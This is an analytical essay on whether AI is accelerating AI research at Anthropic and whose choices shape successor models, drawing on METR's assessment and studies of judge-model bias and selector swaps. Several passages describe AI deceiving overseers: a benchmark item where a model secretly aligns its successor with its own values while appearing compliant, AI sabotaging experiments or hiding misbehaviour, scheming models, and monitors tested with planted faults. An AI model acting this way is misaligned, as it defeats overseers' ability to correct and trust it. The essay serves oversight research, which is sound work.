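Leading AI companies have rules for when AI's contribution to building AI requires stronger safeguards, and most of them set a threshold, such as a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic may already have crossed one, which raises the question of whether crossing it would show a change of kind.

### The thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safeguards to what its models can do. The version that took effect in July 2026 covers "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions:

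1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The plausible reason is that AI has automated AI research, and not that computing power or other inputs grew faster.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI that improves AI, given here in their 2025 wording. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two more after a two-day workshop with 20 people from research, industry, civil society and policymaking. The paper calls these two "communication tools, not triggers for action", so no company has to act on them.

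| Threshold | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An AI agent outperforms human research scientists, or a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
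| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
| Clymer and colleagues, dependence | A company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers |
| Clymer and colleagues, rapid improvement | AI agents can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help |

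In the last condition, "quickly" means within about a year, and "little human help" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. The computing power must be less than 100 times what leading developers use for training.

These conditions can be tested on older tools. A software company that gave up compilers and went back to writing machine code by hand would probably lose much more than half its output, so by the dependence measure, compilers passed the threshold decades ago. Yet a correct compiler passes none of its own traits to its successor, so a company can depend completely on a tool that has no influence on what the company makes.

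The conditions about full automation are harder to dismiss, because a system that needs almost no human help leaves people few choices to make. But these conditions describe what AI can do, and a company with a system capable of replacing a research team could still have the team choose the data and the rewards.

Developers can still use the thresholds for their intended purpose, which is to decide when certain protections should be ready. Clymer and colleagues worry about "adaptation lag", in which capabilities improve faster than governments and safety teams can respond. A doubling of the pace matters for that purpose regardless of what caused it or who made the decisions.

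### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The best outside evidence on pace comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working on it full-time from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic shared material that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used for training, and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, according to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating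 AI development amid slowdown calls*).

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement behind this is an index called AECI. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one. Bot Mutiny gives several of METR's figures:

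- Since October 2025, AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so that a trend fitted to all developers' models predicts Anthropic's poorly. Whether Anthropic has met its threshold depends heavily on which explanation is right.

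Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Including the newer internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell when a company crosses a threshold based on speed, because they can't test the most relevant models.

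### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic's second condition concerns the cause, on which the public evidence is more limited. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

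According to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, but it couldn't publish the evidence. METR says much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers can therefore dispute METR's conclusions about the pace, but they mostly have to trust its judgment that AI was the main cause.

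Even if AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, it is unclear whether the condition is met. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. AI's share of the increase is then 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to be about 2.25 times the old rate. On a strict reading of the condition, one could say that Anthropic is still some way off, but if the doubling only has to be mostly due to AI, one could say it is nearly there.

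Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. Training compute is only part of a company's computing power. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas worth testing has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

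software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the logarithm of the resulting speed-up. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

The argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do rather than on a record of what it bought. A deeper problem is that there is no single correct way to divide the credit between AI and compute, because each is of little use without the other. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made more experiments worth running, then AI was also a cause of the purchase. A threshold that depends on dividing the credit will always be open to dispute.

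### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's public risk report for August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

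METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had at the time. Anthropic then wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded, as a personal opinion, that Anthropic had already met this threshold.

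These positions are closer together than they sound. Nobody involved thinks the speed-up is as low as 1.2 or as high as 5, and the confidence interval on AECI growth alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A company may need a fixed number to make a promise that others can hold it to. But the development process doesn't change between a speed-up of 1.97 and one of 2.03, because the same people are making the same choices with help from the same models.

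### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra argues that doubling progress is more dramatic than it sounds, because AI would have to make researchers about ten times faster to achieve it.

Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. Cotra treats better algorithms as a multiplier on compute, since halving the compute needed for a result is as good as doubling the number of chips. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they used to supply half of all progress, they would have to supply three times as much, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they used to supply two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. To allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

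Next, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and research compute are equally important:

software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × (research compute)^0.5

If research compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up faster. Cotra thinks the necessary factor may have risen to about 10 after several months at the new pace, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

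Cotra compares this tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This is different from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because ten people working at once get in each other's way and some work has to happen in order. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines this kind of speed-up, called serial labour acceleration, by how a company would value its AI against faster staff. At a factor of 4, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having its technical staff work without AI but get four hours of work done in every hour.

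The calculation's main weakness is that squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table repeats Cotra's first two steps for different speeds of progress, assuming that algorithms previously supplied half of all progress. The last column also assumes that the company adds research compute in proportion to the extra labour, as Tadepalli expects.

| Speed of progress | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed, no extra research compute | Labour needed, research compute grows in step |
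|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

METR either measured each of these speeds or considered it possible. AI has made researchers between 1.6 and 25 times as productive, depending on which speed is right and how much research compute Anthropic added. The choice of equation affects the estimate much less. Cotra's range of 4 to 9 becomes about 3.5 to 7.4 with Greenblatt's exponents instead of equal ones.

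Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate that internal models speed up their work by about 12 times. But people are poor judges of this. In a survey of AI use by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects speed to overstate value, presumably because people spend some of the time they save on things that weren't worth doing before. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed a survey of Anthropic staff and judged that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

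Even if the tenfold figure were exactly right, it would only express AI's contribution as hours of human work. Hours Claude spent fixing a crash and hours it spent deciding which reward to use would both count as labour, and the total wouldn't show how many there were of each. In Cotra's image of the bubble, the people inside make all the same choices as before, only sooner. That may be a good way to think about pace, but it assumes the tool view from the start.

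### How much of the work AI leads

Measures of AI's share of the work seem more promising, because they at least describe who does what. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI with automation levels from AL0, where AI isn't involved in a task, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. At AL3, "AI collaborates", which means that agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At AL4, "AI leads", and people supervise and approve.

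According to Anthropic figures reported by Pistillo and colleagues, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so AI collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work without leading it and played a smaller part or none in the rest. However, METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

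A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, and some forecasters have projected it forward. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the work could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Extrapolating from half a year of data is risky, especially if Anthropic handed over the easiest tasks first.

The scale has an advantage over any measure of speed because it reflects who makes the decisions within a task. Between AL3 and AL4, many of those decisions pass from a person to a model, and the selection view is partly about this shift. If a company reported the level of each task, outsiders could begin to see where a model's leanings might affect its successor.

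The 26% figure doesn't show how the tasks Claude leads are spread across lines of research. Claude could lead about a quarter of the tasks in every line, with people leading the rest and regularly handling whatever Claude produced. It could also lead every task in about a quarter of the lines and few tasks anywhere else, so that a piece of work could go from idea to result without a person leading any step.

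The percentage also depends on how the company counts work. Suppose two companies each divide their work into 100 equal tasks. AI leads 26 tasks at the first company, all of which make training code run faster. It leads only 4 at the second: writing the grading guide, judging the answers, filtering the data and choosing which checkpoint to keep. The first company has the higher percentage, but a model's tendencies have far more chances to reach its successor at the second.

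A high level on the scale doesn't necessarily mean much influence. AlphaEvolve's search for tile sizes ran with hardly any human involvement but had almost no effect on what the next Gemini was like. By contrast, a judge model may apply a one-line instruction under close human direction and still shift thousands of rewards.

### What speed and share leave out

The speed of development and AI's share of the work don't establish whether people or models choose what shapes the next model. People can still make all of those choices when development is much faster, and a model can shape its successor without speeding anything up.

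METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment that comes close to the first of these cases. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8, which is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. But METR had chosen the task and the measure of success, and a faster script that does the same calculations trains the same model.

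The experiment by Kim and colleagues is an example of the opposite case. Student models came to prefer owls because of another model's choice of photographs. Training was no faster, so an index like AECI would have shown no change. A measure of share would have been the same for the owl-preferring selector and the neutral one, since a model chose the photographs in both cases.

The difference also shows up in the inheritance model, where *r* is the share of a deviation that passes to the next generation and *b* is the deviation each generation adds. Suppose a company doubles its pace from two generations of models a year to four. In five years it will produce 20 generations instead of 10. The table shows how far the latest model deviates from what the developers intended, assuming no deviation at the start.

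| *r* | Two generations a year | Four generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0*b* | 2.0*b* |
| 1.05 | 12.6*b* | 33.1*b* |

Whether there is a problem depends on *r*, and speed only affects how soon it arrives. If traits fade, doubling the pace makes almost no difference, because the deviation has already levelled off. If they grow, the faster company gets into trouble much sooner, but the slower one is heading for the same trouble.

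Speed could still change *r* indirectly, which is the best reason to keep tracking it. People who have to approve ten times as many proposals will look at each one less closely, so more of a model's leanings may get through. Toner and colleagues also expect faster research to leave less time for human review and to produce less that people can read. If the pace doubles, that is a good reason to check whether people still understand what they approve. Measuring pace can't replace that check, because a company might have doubled its pace by automating only work that leaves no trace in the successor, or lost control of an important choice while its pace stayed the same.

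### Which disagreements more data can settle

A few more years of such figures may not settle whether the change is one of degree or of kind. Toner and colleagues found that each camp at their workshop could explain away contrary evidence even on the question the figures bear on most directly, whether AI progress will speed up sharply or level off.

People could easily dispute METR's estimate in the same way. Someone who expects a plateau can argue that it covers well-specified tasks, which AI learns first, and that progress will slow once only the messy work remains. Someone who expects an explosion can attribute the lower figure of 1.4 to outdated benchmarks or to developers with less automation. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop acceleration over the next year. But Toner and colleagues observe that when nobody has seen a bottleneck yet, it is hard to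 know whether none exists or one just hasn't begun to matter.

The automation levels have the same limitation. Toner and colleagues describe two futures in which AI takes over more and more of the research. In one, each improvement makes the next one easier and capabilities explode. In the other, the work becomes just as automated, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off. The share of work that AI leads would rise in both, so a rise from 1% to 26%, or even to 90%, doesn't show which one we are in.

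The workshop's finding applies to predictions of future pace based on data about pace so far. Either camp can discount contrary data by saying that the pace will change later. The disagreement over who shapes the successor can be tested without waiting for future changes in pace. A developer could train two otherwise identical successors, one on a person's choices and one on a model's, and measure any difference between them. People could still argue about whether the test resembled real development, but a later bottleneck or breakthrough in AI research wouldn't change the result.

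## Thresholds based on who does the selecting

An observation that could decide between the tool view and the selection view would have to meet three conditions:

1. The two views predict different results, and people on both sides commit to those predictions in advance.
2. Someone can measure it, either from a company's records or in an experiment.
3. It concerns the successor's traits, or people's power to change them.

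Anthropic's speed threshold meets only the second.

The third condition has two parts because either can occur without the other. A model's leanings might pass to its successor while people can still remove them easily. People might also lose the ability to correct faults unrelated to any model's leanings.

### Closed lines of research

A line of research is closed when AI leads every task in it, even if people are still involved in most work elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the automation level of each type of task and to flag closed lines, which a company-wide average can hide. Anthropic has published only averages and a statement that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. But a line can be closed without full autonomy, because people still approve the work when AI leads a task.

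The same report proposes tracking how much computing power agents may use for experiments without asking anyone. Suppose a small trial model costs $2,000 to train. An agent with a $10,000 allowance can run five trials, while an agent with $1 million can run 500. If each agent reports only its best result, the first has chosen one result out of five before anyone else is involved, which is about 2.3 bits of selection. The second has chosen one out of 500, or about 9 bits.

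Companies could calculate both measures from records they presumably already keep. But neither measure distinguishes between the two views, because a line of work like AlphaEvolve's search for tile sizes is also consistent with the tool view. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with an automated researcher that could design new architectures and work on aligning successors. A closed line is a reason for concern if its tasks include choosing data, rewards or tests. Even then, someone would have to examine the successor to find out whether those choices had affected it.

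### Deliberately flawed proposals

A company could test its approvers by planting deliberately flawed AI proposals and counting how many they reject. Pistillo and colleagues note that US airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results they don't know. Apollo Research has planted faults to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI.

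In Aghion and Tirole's model, the rejection rate for flawed proposals would help to estimate *E*, the chance that the boss is informed. The rate for sound proposals is also needed, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every flaw. A reviewer who rejects 90% of flawed proposals and 10% of sound ones is exercising judgement, whereas one who rejects 60% of flawed proposals and 55% of sound ones is close to guessing.

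The biggest decisions are also rare. If executives rejected 18 of 20 planted proposals, their true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and a company doesn't make 20 release decisions in a year. The measured rate would probably also be too high, since people look harder when they suspect a test.

A low score would seriously weaken the claim that human approval amounts to human control, but a high score would support that claim less strongly, because an executive could reject every bad proposal and still accept whichever good one the model preferred.

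Slanting the AI's advice would be a better test than planting an error in it. In cases where both plans are reasonable, the company could have the AI argue to half of its approvers for spending the next month on better data, and to the other half for spending it on longer training. The coin-toss experiment that produced the 86% figure used the same design, but here the participants would be AI researchers making decisions in their own field. If their choices matched the AI's side only about half the time, that would be good evidence for the tool view, because it would suggest that approvers still decide for themselves.

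### Whether people understand what they approve

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and study its code and records. The auditors then question the staff responsible, at short notice, for about ninety minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

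At least one of them has to answer adequately about every important aspect. The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't expect anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers mostly can't.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including release to its own staff, until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to roll back affected releases.

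A modest number of audits would reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 25%, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding something. If *f* is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits, and 17 would find nothing about 42% of the time.

There is some indirect evidence from open-source AI projects that understanding may be slipping. Bodkin and colleagues compared code changes from 224 organisations in early 2024 with changes between late 2025 and mid-2026. At the median, regular contributors submitted 183% more code by the end. People still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use. But by June 2026 the number of comments per line had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest.

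With 2.83 times as much code at 36–46% of the old comment rate, the total number of comments was roughly 1.0 to 1.3 times what it had been. People seem to have written about as many comments as before and spread them over almost three times as much code. That looks more like a fixed supply of attention than growing carelessness, though the newer code may also have needed fewer comments. The work of open-source volunteers and companies may also differ from work inside a leading AI company.

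Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at such a company. The proposed pilot would take two outside auditors about three months and 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of staff time, for at least 22 audits. If the auditors found no gaps, that could mean the staff understand their work well or that the audit is too easy. To find out which, the auditors could also question a few people who had only read an AI's summary of the work. If those people passed too, a pass would be little evidence that the staff understand their work.

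Audits meet the third condition because they concern people's power to change the successor, and a company could run them now. But they would probably miss AI-shaped selection. A team could explain every line of its data filter, and how it chose the cut-off, without knowing that the judge model gives higher scores to text with an encyclopedic tone. The audit doesn't require people to explain why a model behaves as it does, and the judge's bias is part of that explanation. A team could also fail the audit because of tangled code that affects only training speed.

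### Metrics for decisions and oversight

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers. They are particularly interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Five of the metrics bear on who decides:

| Metric | What a company would record | Main difficulty here |
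|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI drew up the options, and whether people adopted its recommendation largely unchanged | It depends on what staff report |
| Oversight retrospectives | How much AI output has defects, and how closely people had reviewed it | A leaning isn't a defect |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | A leaning requires no such attempt |
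| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the rules |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on tasks such as reviewing AI output | A long review may change nothing |

The survey of high-stakes decisions comes closest to addressing the question. Its draft items include whether AI generated the options that people chose from, which matters because a shortlist can settle most of a decision. However, the coin-toss experiment showed that people are unreliable at reporting this influence. Chan and colleagues also point out that researchers may have reputational reasons to play down AI's role.

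Companies could avoid the problem by recording the AI's options and recommendation alongside each final decision and counting how often the decision matches the recommendation. This would take little work, but a match could mean either that people deferred to the AI or that they would have chosen the same option anyway because it was better. To distinguish between these, a company would need to randomly vary which option the AI recommends.

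Most of the metrics are also lagging indicators, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. By the time defects rise, models trained with the affected work may already be helping to build the next ones. The metrics are still useful, though. If AI drew up the options for more and more major decisions while defects in its work also increased, a company would have a good reason to slow down, whichever view was right.

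### Swapping the selector

None of these measures examines the successor itself. A selector-swap comparison would, by changing who does the choosing and keeping everything else the same:

1. Fix the candidates, the written criterion, the number to keep, the starting model and the training method.
2. Have people, model A and model B each make the selection separately.
3. Train several successors on each selector's choices, using the same set of random seeds for each selector.
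4. Measure traits that the criterion didn't mention, from a list fixed in advance.

Unlike Wheeler's check on compilers, this comparison has no correct output to match, so it has to show that the successors differ by more than chance would explain.

Kim and colleagues had owl-preferring models choose between near-identical photographs. As a control, they trained a second set of neutral selectors to measure how much students differed when no selector had a special preference. In Qwen3-VL, the shift towards owls was about 45 times the average difference between the two neutral groups, but in Gemma 4 it was only about three times.

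A full comparison should also include a second human team, because two human teams given the same instructions may produce different successors, as Buckley and Burgess did with their sheep. Without a second team, a critic could fairly say that the models differed from the first team only in the way another group of people might have.

The list of traits could include length, caution, flattery, refusals on particular subjects, and how a model would treat its own successor. One benchmark question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lets the model choose to align its successor with its own values while making the successor look aligned with the official specification. A criterion for choosing clear explanations would not cover this behavior. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the benchmark's questions, so if a Claude model were one of the selectors, the questions might reflect some of its leanings. It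 would be safer to have people or an unrelated model write the tests.

### What partial swaps have found

Nobody seems to have published the full comparison with people and two models, but researchers have swapped one judge model for another. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned one point, a rejected answer nothing, and "I don't know" half a point.

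Before training, the Llama model knew the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. The researchers then set four judges to accept as many answers as an answer key would, so that all were equally strict. On questions that weren't in the training set, this is how many of those capitals the model afterwards refused to give:

| Source of the reward | Known capitals refused |
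|---|---|
| Answer key | 2% |
| Gemma judge | 3% |
| OLMo judge | 7% |
| Mistral judge | 38% |
| Qwen judge | 42% |

The criterion was correctness in every case, so the large differences came from which model did the judging. These were ordinary judges that nobody had given a special preference, and they still influenced what was selected. This is some of the best evidence so far for the selection view.

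The change came from judgements on only 12 of the 750 training questions, those about capitals of former states that the model knew. The researchers copied the Qwen judge's verdicts on the other questions and set these 12 by hand. The model refused 5% of questions about such capitals when they accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when they rejected them all. Its overall accuracy and its rate of saying "I don't know" did not reveal that it was refusing most questions in a category.

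The judges also shared this doubt. When Yue and Vance made the judges stricter and took a majority vote of five, one student still lost 85% of the capitals it knew and the other lost 95%. Comparing only model A with model B could therefore miss a large effect common to both, so the comparison needs a human group or an answer key.

Other results in the same study support the tool view. A judge's verdict on a single answer, right or wrong, mostly affected only that question. Even training with the answer key corrected only about one new answer in a hundred. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the student of the strict Qwen judge correctly gave 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so those answers weren't lost. Once someone had found the problem, they could fix it by changing twelve verdicts.

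In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) looked for a much fainter effect. Their student models wrote only invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that had been instructed or trained to favor one animal scored the output. They paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favored a different animal. The preference passed to the student in 17 of 46 valid conditions. The shifts were mostly tiny, and they detected none when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

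A swap may therefore show a large effect, a tiny one or none, depending on the trait and the models. A null result from a single version of the swap would apply only to that version.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose a trait the criterion didn't mention, such as giving overconfident medical advice, appears in 5% of answers from successors with human selectors and in 7% from successors with model A. With 2,000 prompts for each, the standard error of the difference is

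√(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0075

or 0.75 percentage points. The difference of 2 points is about 2.7 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the two models really had the same rate.

But this shows only that two particular models differ. Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained on exactly the same selection would differ too. If their rates typically varied by 1.5 points from run to run, the standard error of the difference between two single runs would be about 2.25 points, and a gap of 2 points would be almost no evidence that the selection made a difference. Adding prompts would hardly help, because the standard error would still be 2.1 points with an unlimited number of them.

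Extra training runs help. With five runs per selector, the difference would be about 2 standard errors, and with nine it would be about 2.7 again, which for three selectors means 27 runs in total.

Variation of this size is realistic, although it depends on the trait. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that accuracy ranged over 7.7 percentage points across three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. That range was larger than the effect of any change the researchers tried in the data or training recipe. The language in which the model reasoned was the same in all three runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five models trained on the same data received different harmfulness scores, and the differences were sometimes substantial.

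Pairing runs can reduce the number needed, because some of the randomness affects both runs in a pair and cancels out. Kim and Choi found that this shared noise varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the signal they were looking for. They still used 8 to 28 pairs in each condition.

Testing many traits also raises the chance of a false alarm. If someone checks 20 unrelated traits and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A surprising difference should therefore count only if it appears again in fresh runs.

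### What each view should concede

If the tool view is right, successors will be much the same whoever applies a clear criterion, at least in ways people care about. On the selection view, they will differ in traits the criterion doesn't specify, in line with each selector's leanings. Defenders of the tool view can accept some differences if people can remove them, so the experiment needs a second round, in which the researchers would add the affected trait to the criterion, have everyone select again, and train new successors.

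| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Changing the selector matters no more than repeating a run | The tool view, for this step and these traits |
| Models A and B differ about as much as two human teams do | Selectors matter, but models have no special effect |
| Models have a larger effect than people, which disappears once the criterion names the trait | AI-shaped selection exists, but people can correct it |
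| The effect persists, or other unwanted traits replace it | The selection view, including some loss of control |

Both sides could still explain away a bad result. Defenders of the tool view might say the criterion was too vague, and defenders of the selection view might say the researchers had measured the wrong traits. To prevent this, they would have to agree on the criterion and the list of traits beforehand. If the effect persisted after people had named the trait, defenders of the tool view would have to concede that stating a goal isn't always enough to control the outcome. If repeated comparisons on realistic tasks found no effect, defenders of the selection view would have to concede that the leanings of judge models rarely matter.

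If people and models selected differently, that wouldn't show which of them had departed from the criterion. It might be the people, as when Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers that the developers hadn't wanted, and the models might be applying it more faithfully. An answer key can settle this for some tasks, but for something like good writing, people would have to compare the successors and decide which they had meant to ask for.

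One swap also covers only one generation, so it could show that a model's leanings reach its successor, but not whether they grow from there. To estimate *r*, the share of a deviation that passes on, researchers would have to let each successor select for the next over several generations, which would multiply the cost.

### Cost and scale

Even a leading company can't afford to train 27 full-size models for an experiment. Researchers who work with much smaller models also economise on training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that most of its results come from a single model because training another costs much more than testing the same one on more episodes.

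The comparison is most practical in post-training, where developers can start many runs from one base model, or in pretraining on small models. Results from either might not fully carry over to a full-size successor. A larger model might pick up subtler patterns from the selected data, or it might depend less on any one selector because it learns from more sources. Researchers could run the comparison at three or four model sizes to see whether the effect shrinks or grows, although a trend among small models might not continue in larger ones.

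A large company could easily afford a human team to select data. At a minute per page, people could rate the 460,000 pages behind the FineWeb-Edu filter in about 7,700 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person. Replacing the AI that selects research directions would be much harder, because human researchers may need weeks to do what agents do in days, and a company would have to pursue both sets of ideas.

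A company could start with the cheapest useful version, which would cover one post-training stage and a few dozen traits, using two judge models and a sample of human judgements. The company already has the models and the tests.

### Whether safety evidence carries over

Developers learned to interpret safety tests mostly from models for which people did much of the selecting. If AI now does more of the selecting, a good score may not mean quite what it used to.

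The students in Yue and Vance's experiment are a small example. Those with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions. Students that had received random rejections, and said "I don't know" equally often, withheld 26.6. By these totals the two groups seemed equally cautious, although the judges' students had stopped answering most questions about former states. The test was accurate, but it didn't cover that topic, where the judges' leanings had an effect.

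The problem could be worse if AI also produces the safety evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the programme could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

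They argue that because developers train agents on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Some may be mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

The other part is how developers combine results. Suppose they start with a 20% probability that the next model is scheming, and ten studies each produce evidence that is twice as likely if it isn't scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the odds fall from 1 in 4 to 1 in 4,096, a probability of about 0.02%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one study, which would leave the probability at about 11%. Copies of one model can produce many studies and are likely to share assumptions.

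In most sciences, later experience corrects such errors. Bowkis and colleagues don't think developers can rely on this, because developers might discover an error only after deploying a dangerous model.

The programme depends on the hope that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the current one can do the research needed to align its successor. Chan and colleagues add that automation could strengthen oversight. AI agents leave extensive logs, and developers can monitor the agents constantly, which would be unacceptable for human staff. AI could also make checking easier and leave researchers more time for it, and more capable systems might make fewer errors than people. They compare this to high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended.

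Anthropic's experiments with correcting misaligned behaviour give the optimists some direct support, since methods that Claude found also worked on larger models. But the experiments didn't test whether those methods work on models with a different selector.

Traits can also drift when capability grows in small steps. If each model's traits shift slightly in the same direction, each will look fine compared with its predecessor, even when the tenth is far from the first. Developers could guard against this by comparing every new model with the same old one, from before AI did much of the selecting.

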